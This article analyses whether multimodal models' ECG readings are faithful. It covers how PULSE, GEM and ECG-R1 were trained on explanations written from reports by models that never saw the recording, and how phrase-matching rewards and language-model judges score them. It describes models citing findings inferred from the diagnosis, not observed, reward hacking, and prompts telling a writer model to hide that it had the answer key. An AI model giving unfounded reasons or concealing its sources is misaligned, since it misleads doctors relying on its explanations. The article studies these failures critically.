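# Faithfulness of AI-written ECG readings: when the diagnosis is right and the reasons are not

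## What an ECG reading contains and what it means for its reasons to be sound

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and faults in the heart's conduction system. An ECG reading is the written interpretation of the recording. It contains findings, a diagnosis, and the reasons that link the two. Findings are statements that anyone with the recording can check, such as "QRS duration is above 120 ms".

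Cardiologists write ECG readings, and ECG machines print short automatic ones. Multimodal language models, which take in images or signals as well as text, now also write fluent readings that give reasons for the diagnosis. Those reasons can help a doctor check the diagnosis only if they are sound. A correct diagnosis is weak evidence that they are, because a model can name the right condition while citing findings that are absent from the recording or that played no part in its answer.

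### Leads, waves and intervals

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to produce 12 leads. A lead here is a view of the heart's electrical activity from one direction, not a wire, and the machine computes it as the voltage between two points. *Electrocardiography*, the Merck Manual entry by Cascino and Shea, groups the leads by plane, with I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF in a vertical plane and V1 to V6 in a horizontal one. V1 sits just to the right of the breastbone and V6 on the left side of the chest. Leads I, aVL, V5 and V6 show the heart from the left, and cardiologists call them the lateral leads.

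The line goes up when electrical activation moves towards a lead's positive electrode and down when it moves away. One heartbeat therefore produces a different shape in each of the 12 leads, and a finding such as "notched R wave" means little until the reader knows which lead it refers to.

Each beat follows the same sequence. The P wave comes first and appears as the atria, the heart's upper chambers, activate. The QRS complex follows as the ventricles, the large pumping chambers, activate. Its Q wave is an initial downward stroke, its R wave is the first upward stroke, and its S wave is the downward stroke after that, though many leads lack one or two of the three. A lowercase letter, as in "q wave", means the deflection is small. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover electrically.

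The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally close to flat because all the ventricular muscle cells stay at about the same voltage during this phase, leaving little difference for the electrodes to pick up (Rautaharju, Surawicz and Gettes, *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram Part IV*, 2009). Muscle that is short of blood disturbs that balance and shifts the segment up or down, so doctors look at the ST segment first when they suspect a heart attack.

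Much of a reading consists of intervals between these waves. The limits below are those of Cascino and Shea, for adults.

| Interval | What it spans | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| PR | Start of the P wave to start of the QRS complex | 100 to 200 ms |
| QRS | Start to end of the QRS complex | 70 to 100 ms |
| QTc | Start of the QRS complex to end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate | 350 to 450 ms in men, 360 to 460 ms in women |

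The correction in the last row matters because the QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up. The usual formula divides the measured QT by the square root of the time between beats, with both in seconds. A QT of 400 ms at 60 beats per minute gives a QTc of 400 ms, which is normal. The same QT at 100 beats per minute gives a QTc of about 516 ms, which is well above the limit for either sex.

These limits are conventions, and they differ a little between authorities. *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram Part III*, by Surawicz, Childers and colleagues in the same 2009 series, classifies a QRS duration as abnormal only above 110 ms in anyone older than 16. It cites a sample of 725 normal men whose QRS durations ranged from 74 to 114 ms. The method of measurement also changes the number. Surawicz and colleagues prefer a global measurement,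 from the earliest start of the QRS complex in any lead to the latest end in any lead, which is by definition longer than a measurement from a single lead. Two people can therefore measure the same heartbeat correctly and get different durations, so anyone who marks a model's "148 ms" as true or false has to decide first which measurement to use.

### From findings to a diagnosis

Complete left bundle branch block is a good example of how findings combine. Normally the electrical impulse runs from the atria down a shared bundle of fibres and then through left and right branches, so both ventricles activate almost together. In this condition the left branch conducts too slowly or not at all, so the left ventricle activates after the right.

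The ventricles take longer to activate, so the QRS complex widens. The late part of the activation travels leftwards, towards the lateral leads and away from V1. Queen's University's *Analysis and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, a teaching text, describes the result as a steep and often notched R wave in leads I and V6, with no Q wave before it, and a deep S wave in V1.

The formal criteria are stricter. For adults, Surawicz and colleagues list a QRS duration of at least 120 ms; a broad R wave in I, aVL, V5 and V6 that is notched or slurred (thickened and sloping where a normal wave is sharp); no q wave in I, V5 or V6; and an R wave that takes more than 60 ms to peak in V5 and V6. The ST segment and T wave usually point the opposite way from the QRS complex. The deep S wave in V1, which teaching texts stress, is not a separate item on their list.

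No single criterion is enough to diagnose left bundle branch block. A QRS duration of 120 ms or more, for example, is also a criterion for complete right bundle branch block, in which the right ventricle is activated late. The shape of the QRS complex distinguishes the two. In right bundle branch block, V1 or V2 typically has a second upward wave after the S wave, and leads I and V6 have a wide S wave. A wide QRS complex that fits neither pattern is labeled nonspecific intraventricular conduction disturbance.

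The meaning of a T wave also depends on context. A downward T wave in the lateral leads can be a sign of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle). In left bundle branch block it is expected, because the changed order of activation changes the order of recovery. Rautaharju and colleagues recommend labelling it as a by-product of the block. They also report that isolated T-wave abnormalities are often misdiagnosed as ischaemia or infarction.

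Researchers who test models have to turn such criteria into something a program can apply. Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, wrote a logic diagram for each of 17 diagnoses and had three board-certified internal medicine specialists validate them. Their fullest path to complete left bundle branch block runs through four findings:

- a prolonged QRS duration
- dominant S waves in V1 and V2
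- a QRS complex in the lateral leads that is a single upward wave without a Q wave
- notched R waves in the lateral leads

This is close to the 2009 list, except that it lists the S waves separately. The diagram also has a second path to the same diagnosis, and the diagram for left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened left ventricle) has seven paths. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* that experts often cite different but equally valid sets of features for the same diagnosis. A reading can therefore leave out a textbook finding and still be well argued.

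### One invented ECG and three readings of it

The following recording and readings are invented. An adult's ECG has a global QRS duration of 148 ms. V1 and V2 have deep S waves. The R waves in I, aVL, V5 and V6 are broad and slurred, with no q wave before them, but only those in V5 and V6 are notched at the top. The R wave takes 70 ms to peak in V5 and V6, and the ST segments and T waves point the opposite way from the QRS complexes. The correct diagnosis is complete left bundle branch block.

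> Reading A: The QRS duration is 148 ms. V1 and V2 have deep S waves. I, aVL, V5 and V6 have broad, slurred R waves and no q waves, with notching in V5 and V6. This is complete left bundle branch block.

> Reading B: The QRS duration is 172 ms. V1 and V2 have deep S waves. Leads I, aVL, V5 and V6 have broad, slurred R waves and no q waves, with notching in I and aVL. This is complete left bundle branch block.

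> Reading C: The QRS duration is 148 ms. There are deep S waves in V1 and V2. The R waves in I, aVL, V5 and V6 are broad and slurred, without q waves, and are notched in V5 and V6. This is complete right bundle branch block.

Reading A is right throughout. Reading B has the right diagnosis, but its QRS duration is 24 ms too long and its notches are in the wrong leads. Reading C has the same true findings as reading A, but the conclusion based on them is wrong.

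### Four questions

We can ask four questions about an ECG reading: whether the diagnosis is right, whether the findings it cites are present in the recording, whether those findings support the diagnosis, and whether the model used them to reach it. Each question has its own term, and the answers differ among the three readings.

| Question | Term | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
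| Is the diagnosis right? | Diagnostic accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are the findings in the recording? | Grounding | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Do the findings support the diagnosis? | Deduction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the findings produce the answer? | Faithfulness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Diagnostic accuracy is how often a model's stated diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. It is the easiest of the four to measure because it requires only those two labels. It does not cover anything between the recording and the label, so readings A and B get the same score.

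A reading is grounded if the findings it cites are present in the recording, in the leads and at the values stated. Oh and colleagues break grounding into three tasks: pick the leads that show the finding, pick the stretch of the tracing where it occurs, and pick the range that contains the measured value. For a prolonged QRS duration, the ranges are 10 ms wide from 120 to 160 ms, with one more for anything longer. The true duration of 148 ms falls in the range from 140 to 150 ms, and reading B's 172 ms falls in the one above 160 ms. A reading can be partly grounded. If the QRS duration, the S waves, the broad slurred R waves, the missing q waves and the notches count as five findings, reading B has three right. It scores 60% if a scorer counts findings, and fails if every finding must be correct.

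Deduction is the step from findings to diagnosis, judged against accepted clinical criteria on the assumption that the findings are true. Reading B passes because left bundle branch block would still be the right conclusion if the QRS duration were 172 ms and the notches were in I and aVL. Its errors are easy to miss because both false statements fit the diagnosis as well as the true ones would. Reading C fails because right bundle branch block requires a second upward wave in V1 or V2 and a wide S wave in I and V6, and reading C cites neither.

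Deduction can fail even when the diagnosis and every finding are correct. Suppose reading A went straight from its first sentence to "complete left bundle branch block". The 148 ms measurement and the diagnosis would both be correct, but a wide QRS complex fits right bundle branch block just as well. Xu and colleagues use a similar case, the statement that the intervals between beats are "irregularly irregular", which implies atrial fibrillation (a disordered rhythm of the upper chambers). Checking whether the beats are irregularly spaced requires the patient's recording, while checking whether such spacing implies atrial fibrillation requires only cardiology textbooks. Xu and colleagues test these separately, calling the first perception, which corresponds to grounding, and the second deduction.

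A reading is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the model's answer. Two models could both write reading A, word for word, but reach it differently. One measures the QRS complex, examines the shapes in V1 and the lateral leads, and bases its diagnosis on them. The other matches the whole tracing to a familiar pattern, settles on left bundle branch block, and then writes findings that usually accompany that label, including a QRS duration that happens to be correct. Because the text is identical, the only way to tell the models apart is to change the input, either by narrowing the QRS complex to see whether the answer changes or by removing the recording to see whether the same findings still appear. Oh and colleagues ran controls of the second kind on three models, once without the ECG and once with another patient's ECG in its place.

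Faithfulness does not depend on grounding either. If a model misjudged the width of the QRS complex as 172 ms and relied on that figure, this part of reading B is faithful even though it is false.

Faithfulness still matters when the other three answers are yes, although physicians take shortcuts too. Oh and colleagues concede that a clinician may confirm a diagnosis from one very certain finding without working through the remaining criteria, and a cardiologist who recognises left bundle branch block at a glance may write down why only afterwards. A grounded reading with a valid deduction also gives the doctor a good argument for the diagnosis, wherever the argument came from. But it doesn't show whether the model will be right about the next patient. If something else in the image caused the answer, it can mislead the model on another ECG, and the explanation there may look just as orderly.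 A doctor who has learned to trust the model because its reasons kept checking out would have no warning that this diagnosis was wrong.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a clinician, but plausibility does not answer any of the four questions. Reading B is as plausible as reading A, and a cardiologist without the tracing would have no reason to prefer either. Reading B's terms are correct, its QRS duration is within the range seen in left bundle branch block, and the criteria allow a notch in leads I and aVL. Both readings discuss the same six of the 12 leads, so lead coverage (the number of leads discussed) does not distinguish them either.

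The same holds for a language-model judge, which scores another model's text against a rubric and a reference text. Oh and colleagues argue that such a judge can confirm that an explanation is medically plausible but not that it is grounded in the ECG, because it is never given the ECG. With reading A as the reference, a judge could still detect the mismatch between 172 and 148, but this check would depend on the reference's writer having measured correctly. If the reference described left bundle branch block only in general terms, reading B would pass.

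Checking whether a reading is plausible catches some errors. Most cardiologists would question reading C because its findings conflict with its diagnosis. That is an error of deduction, which they can see in the text, but they can't see errors of grounding there.

### How a model receives the ECG, and where the recordings come from

A model can receive an ECG as an image of the printed tracing, as the signal (a series of voltages for each lead), or both. GEM, one of the ECG-specific models along with PULSE and ECG-R1, is designed to take both. In their 2026 tests, Oh and colleagues fed the signal to OpenTSLM, a model built for such series, and drew a standard 12-lead image for the others.

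The format of an ECG affects how hard it is to measure accurately. The QRS durations in readings A and B differ by 24 ms. On paper at the usual speed of 25 mm per second, where one millimetre is 40 ms, that difference is 0.6 mm. In a digital signal, it is 12 samples at 500 samples per second and between two and three at 100 samples per second, the rate Oh and colleagues used for OpenTSLM.

Oh and colleagues drew their recordings from two public collections. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, which contains 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients, recorded on Schiller devices between 1989 and 1996. Each ECG has one or more of 71 standard statements about diagnosis, rhythm or wave shape. Of the records, 9,514 are normal, 5,469 have a label for myocardial infarction, 5,235 for ST-segment or T-wave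 changes, 4,898 for conduction disturbances (which include bundle branch blocks) and 2,649 for hypertrophy. Some records fall into more than one of these classes. The statements come from reports written by a cardiologist or the ECG device, and a second cardiologist checked a large fraction of them. Wagner and colleagues split the collection into ten parts and recommend the tenth for testing, because at least one person has reviewed every record in that part.

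*MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) is far larger, with about 800,000 ten-second ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, recorded between 2008 and 2019. Each ECG comes with the machine's short report and global measurements, including where the QRS complex starts and ends.

Both collections suit a test of diagnostic accuracy better than a test of grounding. Oh and colleagues point out that public ECG datasets typically have diagnostic labels but lack the exact wave boundaries and interval measurements needed to check individual findings. MIMIC-IV-ECG includes global measurements, but version 1.0 has none for single leads. A machine's QRS duration could reveal the error in reading B's 172 ms, but not its misplaced notches. Cardiologists' reports would help, and they exist for a little more than 600,000 of the MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings,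 but the 2023 release has only links to them, not their text. The release itself therefore describes each recording only through the machine's report and measurements.

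## How models learn to write explanations from the diagnosis

To learn to explain ECGs, a model needs thousands of recordings paired with good explanations. Public collections have only labels and short reports, and paying cardiologists to write the explanations would be expensive. For PULSE, GEM and ECG-R1, a language model therefore wrote each explanation from the report, which included the diagnosis. A model trained on these explanations can learn to infer the diagnosis from the recording and then the reasons from the diagnosis. Such training can be expected to produce correct diagnoses with unfounded reasons, unless another part of it corrects for this.

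### PULSE: explanations expanded from reports

In *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained PULSE on ECGInstruct, a set of about 1.2 million pairs of ECG images and text. About 121,000 of the pairs concern basic features such as intervals, and about 503,000 involve writing a whole report. To produce most of the text, they gave the reports in PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a text-only language model that never received the images or signals.

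Under one prompt, Llama had to base everything strictly on the report, but write as if it were looking at the ECG and never mention the report. Under another, it had to expand a report to at least four sentences, with "more context and explanation where possible" and no new content. It is hard to add explanation without adding content. A report that consists of "left axis deviation" contains no explanation, so any explanation Llama adds has to come from its general knowledge of cardiology.

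Llama's explanations were sometimes wrong. One sample answer, from a PTB-XL report, lists "peripheral hypotension" and explains it as low blood pressure in the peripheral arteries, which an ECG cannot show. PTB-XL's reports come from Germany, and the original phrase was probably *periphere Niederspannung*, meaning low voltage in the limb leads. The same answer interprets an "exaggerated left type" as increased electrical activity in the left ventricle. That phrase looks like a literal translation of the German term for marked left axis deviation, which concerns the direction of the activity, not its amount. A reader might have noticed both mistakes by checking the tracing, but Llama was given only the text.

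Another error in the training data pairs a correct diagnosis with a wrong reason. The axis of the QRS complex is the average direction in which activation spreads through the ventricles. In left axis deviation, the complex points mainly up in lead I and down in leads II, III and aVF. *GEM* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a training answer from ECGInstruct that describes the complex as pointing down in lead I and up in lead II, which fits right axis deviation, but then gives the correct option, "left axis deviation". This example trained PULSE to support the right label with a reason for the opposite one.

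Liu and colleagues checked the text with a Llama 3 model, which scored each answer from 0 to 5 against the report and took marks off for invented details. Human experts reviewed the low-scoring answers. An answer that quoted the report directly could get no more than 2. The Llama model didn't have the recording either, so the check could catch answers that departed from the report, but not answers that matched the report and misdescribed the recording.

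As in ordinary imitation training, PULSE received the image and the question and was adjusted to make each successive word of the target answer more likely. The score depended only on the match with the target answer, so repeating a false finding from the target counted as correct.

### GEM: measurements, with the report as the answer key

Lan and colleagues wanted explanations that cite numbers from the recording. They used FeatureDB, a program with fixed rules and nothing to train, to measure 14 features of every heartbeat in each of the 12 leads:

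- the heart rate and two intervals between beats
- the amplitude and duration of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave
- the PR, QT and QTc intervals
- the duration and form of the ST segment

That makes 168 series of numbers per ECG. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, used these series to write about 30,000 explanations of up to 300 words each for recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG.

This improves on PULSE's data, since GPT-4o could state a QRS duration that software had measured. But the prompt also contained the report. If the measurements showed an abnormality that the report did not mention, GPT-4o had to "strictly follow and trust the report". It had to present the measurements as its own, treat the report as the ground truth, and write nothing that revealed it had been given the report. Its main task was to find evidence in the ECG "that supports the results". The prompt also forbade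 it to make up explanations.

Giving the report priority over the measurements is reasonable, because automatic measurements of single beats contain errors and an explanation that contradicts its own diagnosis is poor training material. But the report was probably machine-generated too, since the 2023 release of MIMIC-IV-ECG lacks the cardiologists' text. GPT-4o was therefore most likely told to prefer one program's conclusions to another program's measurements.

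Lan and colleagues showed cardiologists a case in which the report consisted only of "Atrial fibrillation". GPT-4o wrote a long explanation of why the ECG showed atrial fibrillation and added that it had found no pattern that suggested ischaemia or infarction. But a cardiologist suspected ischaemia in the chest leads. The prompt would have required GPT-4o to leave out ischaemia even if the measurements had pointed to it, because the report did not mention it.

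The 14 features also leave out the shape of the QRS complex, which is needed to diagnose a bundle branch block. For one patient with right bundle branch block, GPT-4o wrote that V1 had the characteristic "rabbit ears", meaning two upward peaks. It cited a slightly long QRS duration and the amplitudes as evidence, but neither can show a second peak. The statement may well be true, because most patients with this diagnosis have the second peak, but GPT-4o apparently had no data that could confirm it. The prompt refers to an ECG image throughout, yet its template has slots only for the report and the measurements, and the equation that Lan and colleagues give for this step includes no image.

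Exact numbers can also be misleading. One explanation in GEM's training data describes an early beat followed by a "compensatory pause" of 517 ms. A compensatory pause is a longer gap than usual, but beats 517 ms apart give a heart rate of 116 per minute, which is already fast. The older PULSE answer for what looks like the same ECG reports plain sinus rhythm, which is hard to reconcile with the 517 ms figure. The number may be a count of samples mislabeled as milliseconds, since 517 samples at 500 per second would last 1,034 ms.

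Lan and colleagues trained GEM on the 30,000 explanations and 1,156,110 conversations from ECGInstruct, so the explanations made up about 2.5% of the examples. GPT-4o wrote them using the diagnosis from the report and FeatureDB's measurements. When GEM reads a new ECG, it has to produce the same kind of text from only the image, the signal and a question. If it cannot work out the QRS duration from the recording, it can still write a duration that is typical of the diagnosis.

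### Why the findings can come from the label

A little probability notation makes the argument exact. The vertical bar means "given". Training moves the model's probability of writing a finding towards the frequency of that finding in the training explanations. If the writer of those explanations had only the report, then

P(finding | recording, report) = P(finding | report)

Once the report is fixed, the recording carries no further information about what the writer wrote. The model does not have the report when it reads a new ECG, so the best it can do is

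P(finding | recording) = sum over possible reports of P(report | recording) × P(finding | report)

The ECG recording appears only in the first factor. Once a model has inferred the likely report from the recording and learned to write what usually goes with that report, using the recording again would not improve its performance in training. This holds even when the findings come before the diagnosis in the text, because sentence order does not change where the information came from.

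In an example with invented numbers, 100 patients have left bundle branch block, and 60 of them have a notch in the R wave in lead I. The language model that wrote the training explanations had learned to associate this diagnosis with such notches, so it mentioned one in lead I in 90% of its explanations for the diagnosis, whether or not the patient had one.

| What the model does | Mentions a notch, of 60 patients with one | Mentions a notch, of 40 without one |
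|---|---|---|
| Looks for the notch in each ECG | 60 | 0 |
| Repeats what goes with the diagnosis | 54 | 36 |

Both models can diagnose all 100 patients correctly, but 36 of the second model's 90 statements about the notch (40%) are false. The first model's statements about the notch are all true, but it would score worse in training because it fails to predict what the writer wrote.

For GEM the equation needs another term, since GPT-4o also had the measurements:

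P(finding | recording, report) = P(finding | measurements, report)

The measurements come from the recording, so training rewards GEM for reading the QRS duration correctly. The effect is small because the duration takes up only a few characters in an answer of up to 300 words, and training gives every piece of text the same weight. FeatureDB does not measure QRS shape, so the argument about PULSE applies there unchanged. When the measurements show an abnormality that the report omits, the prompt gives the report priority.

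This argument has several limits. Reports contain some findings, such as ST depression in named leads, from a cardiologist or a machine that had the recording. ECGInstruct's short questions about single features also give the model practice in reading the waveform. And the equations describe the text that training rewards, not what happens inside PULSE or GEM. A network may learn to detect notches while learning the diagnosis, then use them in its explanation. The recipes show that nothing in the training explanations requires this, and finding out whether it happens would take experiments.

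Findings that a model infers from the diagnosis are often true. A wide QRS complex is part of the definition of complete left bundle branch block, so a model that has the diagnosis right can correctly report one without measuring anything. Errors occur in findings that vary among patients with the same diagnosis, and in patients whose ECGs are unusual. These are the cases where a doctor would most want the explanation to describe the actual tracing.

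### ECG-R1 and the textbook protocol

In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of GEM's data, which they call "surface-level label imitation". They argue that relying on the supplied labels discourages the writer from pointing out abnormalities the report missed, such as a long QTc. They also found basic medical errors, such as confusing low voltage in the limb leads with the voltage criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy.

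In response, they added instructions to the prompt that condense a textbook chapter on how to read an ECG, from *ECG from Basics to Essentials*, into five phases: technical quality, rate and rhythm; axis, conduction and intervals; voltage and hypertrophy; ischaemia and infarction; and electrolytes and the QT interval. Each phase has explicit limits, such as 120 ms for a wide QRS complex. A sixth step draws the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a text-only language model, then wrote 30,000 explanations from FeatureDB's measurements and the reports. It had to go through every group of leads and rule out alternative diagnoses.

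The protocol should improve deduction. For example, it specifies that left axis deviation means a positive QRS complex in lead I and a negative one in lead II, which would make the reversed explanation in PULSE's data harder to write. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on the same ECGs, once with GEM's explanations and once with their own protocol-based ones. The model trained on the protocol-based explanations scored higher on all seven measures of their rubric.

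The protocol improves grounding much less, because the prompt still includes the answer. It calls the report an "answer key", forbids any mention of it, and requires the reasoning to agree with it. It also describes the ECG image as a placeholder and tells DeepSeek to assume the image is available. DeepSeek had to supply the "visual evidence" for the report's conclusions without seeing the image.

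The first step of the protocol, for example, required DeepSeek to comment on the stability of the baseline, which is not among FeatureDB's 14 features. The prompt's only firm instruction on this is to mention artefacts if the report contains a warning about data quality. Without a warning, DeepSeek had no basis for any comment. Jin and colleagues print four readings by the finished ECG-R1, three of which open with almost the same sentence about good technical quality, a stable baseline and standard calibration. That sentence may be true of all three recordings, but the training text did little to teach the model to check.

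The QTc values in these readings raise a similar doubt. The prompt sets the upper limit of normal at 440 ms. Two of the four readings give a QTc of "approximately 440 ms" and call it normal, but the report for one of those ECGs lists a prolonged QT interval. Two readings are too few to establish a pattern, and the report could be wrong. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ECG-R1 has trouble estimating QT and QTc, and attribute this to uneven numerical information in the training text.

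ECG-R1 was also trained with either the image or the signal missing from half of its examples, so that it could work with whichever one a clinic has. This made its readings from the image alone and from the signal alone more alike. That consistency is useful, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are grounded in the ECG. If both inputs lead the model to the same diagnosis, it will write the same typical findings for both.

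### A reward for matching phrases

After this imitation stage, Jin and colleagues trained ECG-R1 further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several readings of the same ECG, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring readings more likely. They used 3,948 ECGs, with up to ten for each of the 500 most frequent report texts. The score is the sum of three rewards, each worth at most 1. A reading gets the format reward if it contains a reasoning section that is not empty. The other two rewards are for the diagnosis and the evidence.

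The accuracy reward is the Jaccard overlap between the diagnoses in the model's answer and those in the report:

accuracy reward = number of labels in both ÷ number of different labels in either

In one of the four printed cases, for example, the report has four labels: sinus rhythm, ventricular bigeminy (every second beat is an early one from the ventricles), probable left atrial enlargement and prolonged QT interval. ECG-R1 gave only the first two. The lists share two of the four distinct labels, so the formula gives 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

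The formula compares labels as whole strings, so as written it gives no credit for a partial match. In another printed case, the report has "Atrial fibrillation with rapid ventricular response with PVC(s)" (PVCs are early ventricular beats), and the model's label leaves out "with PVC(s)". The report and the model's answer share three labels out of eight, which gives 0.375, and one of the three is "Abnormal ECG".

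The evidence reward is ECG-R1's main novelty. For each training ECG, DeepSeek picks out up to three key phrases from each of the six steps of the reference explanation. The program then looks for those phrases in the corresponding step of the model's reading:

step reward = reference phrases that appear in the model's text ÷ reference phrases for that step

The evidence reward is the average score of the six steps. If the steps score 1, 2/3, 1, 1/3, 0 and 1, they add up to 4 and the average is 0.67. With an accuracy reward of 0.5 and the full format reward of 1, the total is 0.5 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.17 out of a possible 3.

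Such a score compares two texts without checking either against the ECG signal. For example, the invented ECG with left bundle branch block has notched R waves in V5 and V6 but not in lead I. Suppose DeepSeek, working without the tracing, had put the notch in lead I, where textbooks often place it. The reference phrases for the conduction step would then be "QRS duration is prolonged", "deep S wave in V1" and "notched R wave in I". The table shows the scores for three sentences the model might write.

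| Model's text for the step | Phrases matched | Step reward | True of the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The QRS duration is prolonged, with a deep S wave in V1 and a notched R wave in I. | 3 of 3 | 1 | No, the notch is in the wrong lead |
| The QRS duration is prolonged, with a deep S wave in V1 and a notched R wave in V6. | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| The QRS complex lasts 148 ms. V1 has a deep S wave, and the R wave in V6 has a notch. | 0 of 3 | 0 | Yes |

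The false sentence gets the highest reward, and the most precise one gets none because its wording differs. The gap between the first two sentences shrinks to about 0.06 once the program averages over six steps. If the readings are otherwise equal, that gap still determines which one training reinforces, because Jin and colleagues measure each reading against the average for its group and divide by the spread within the group.

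The reference phrases still depend partly on the recording, because some rest on FeatureDB's measurements, and a model that reads the intervals well will match more of them. But the extraction prompt keeps only phrases directly relevant to the diagnostic labels, which are the phrases a model could most easily guess from the diagnosis. The length limit adds to the problem. It is six words in the paper's main text and fewer than four in the prompt printed in its appendix. "Deep S wave in V1" has five words, so under the stricter limit a phrase would often have to leave out the lead.

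The evidence reward kept the length of ECG-R1's readings fairly stable during training. Without it, the readings became shorter, since a brief explanation scored as well as a full one. Diagnostic accuracy hardly changed (79.96% without the reward and 80.29% with it). The reward keeps the reasons in the text but does not check them against the recording. A reward for grounding would have to compare a stated QRS duration, for example, with the duration measured in that recording. Jin and colleagues list training on the measurements themselves as future work.

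### The other ECG-R1

*Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cheng, 2026) describes a second 2026 model named ECG-R1, which answers a single question about patients with inverted T waves. The two models differ in training and task, so readers need the authors' names or the base model to tell which one a result for "ECG-R1" refers to.

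| | ECG-R1 of Jin and colleagues | ECG-R1 of Cheng |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
| Task | Full reading of a 12-lead ECG | Whether T-wave inversion is due to ischaemia, yes or no |
| Input | ECG image, signal or both | ECG image and clinical text |
| Reference for the diagnosis | The ECG report | Coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries |
| What the reward pays for | Format, diagnostic labels and matching phrases | Format and the right yes or no |

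Cheng's reward gives an output 1 point if it consists of exactly one reasoning section and one answer section. An output that meets this condition gets a second point if its answer matches the reference "yes" or "no". The content of the reasoning section does not affect the reward.

The model writes eight outputs for each case, and training compares them. Suppose six have the right answer and score 2, while two have the wrong answer and score 1. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of (2 − 1.75) ÷ 0.43, or about +0.58. It gets the same advantage whether its reasoning describes the T waves accurately, describes them wrongly or does not mention them.

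Cheng acknowledges that the model can reach the right answer through plausible but medically flawed reasoning, a risk researchers call reward hacking. Cheng argues that a penalty for moving too far from a reference model limits this risk, because the reference model had learned from explanations checked by clinicians. However, the abstract presents reinforcement learning as a replacement for that kind of training. GPT-4o had also been given the angiography result when it wrote the explanations, so they too started from the answer. The penalty discourages garbled or repetitive text, but it would do little to prevent a fluent, conventional argument that does not fit the patient, since the reference model would write much the same thing.

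ECG-R1 could also get the answer from the clinical text, which can include a cardiologist's impression of the ECG. To show that the model did not rely on shortcuts in the wording, Cheng compared it with two models that received only the image. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the image-only models were right in 60% and 62% of cases, and ECG-R1 was right in 75%. But a model that took its answer largely from the text would also beat image-only models, so a test with the text alone would be more informative.

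Cheng had two cardiologists, who did not know the reference answers, review 100 of the explanations for consistency with the ECG, logic and clinical accuracy. They judged that 88% gave a sound basis for the diagnosis. This is some evidence that the explanations are grounded in the ECG, and more than the reward alone would lead one to expect. But a sound explanation does little to guarantee a correct diagnosis. If the model was wrong as often in this sample as in the full test at the same hospital, about 25 of the 100 answers were wrong. The cardiologists faulted only 12 explanations, so they would have accepted the reasoning for at least 13 wrong answers.

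## Scoring readings with a rubric and a language-model judge

Cheng needed two cardiologists to review 100 explanations. Comparing many models on thousands of ECGs takes far more reading, so GEM and ECG-R1 use a language model as the judge. The judge applies a rubric (a list of scoring rules) and returns points with a short comment on each. It is given a reference text but not the ECG, so it cannot check a finding that the reference leaves out.

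### GEM's eight scores

Lan and colleagues wrote a rubric with eight scores for GEM and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| Score | Question for the judge | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | Is the diagnosis correct, specific and supported by ECG findings? | 2 for each correct key diagnosis with supporting features, 1 if it is mostly correct but lacks key support, 0 if it is wrong or vague |
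| Analysis completeness | Does the reading discuss all key components, such as rhythm, intervals and waves? | 1 for each feature it addresses correctly, 0 for an omission or error |
| Analysis relevance | Does each explanation support the diagnosis? | 2 for each feature or lead that strongly supports it, 1 for partial support, 0 for unrelated or misleading points |
| Lead coverage | How many of the 12 leads does the reading analyse? | 1 for each lead with an adequate assessment, 0 for an omission or inaccurate description |
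| Lead accuracy | Are the findings for each lead right? | 2 for a close match with expected values, 1 for minor inconsistencies, 0 for a contradiction of ECG norms |
| Feature grounding | Does the reading cite actual ECG features instead of generic terms? | 100 for comprehensive citation linked to the diagnoses, 80 for explicit citation with links, 50 for incomplete citation, 0 for none |
| Evidence-based reasoning | Does the diagnosis follow by logical steps? | 100 for thorough steps, 80 for clear ones, 50 for partial reasoning, 0 for unclear reasoning |
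| Clinical fidelity | Does the reading resemble a clinician's approach? | 100 for a structured approach with all relevant factors, 80 for a structured approach, 50 for a partial one, 0 for no structure |

The first score resembles diagnostic accuracy, but full marks also require supporting features. A reading that consisted only of the words "complete left bundle branch block" could be correct and still get only 1 point out of 2, because it cites none. This distinction can disappear when researchers convert the points to a percentage. Jin and colleagues, who adapted the rubric for ECG-R1, count every diagnosis with more than 0 points as correct, so the bare label and a fully argued diagnosis both score 100%.

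Completeness and relevance are running totals that false statements neither raise nor lower, so a longer reading has more chances to score. Lead coverage works the same way up to its limit of 12. As written, it is stricter than a count of the leads discussed, because an inaccurate description earns no point, but a judge without the tracing can often do little more than count them.

The lead accuracy rule is meant to compare each lead's findings with the reference, but the prompt refers to "expected values" and "ECG norms". If the reference has nothing on lead aVL, the judge can use only its general knowledge of what aVL tends to look like. It could then give 2 points to a typical finding that is absent from this patient's tracing and none to an unusual finding that is present.

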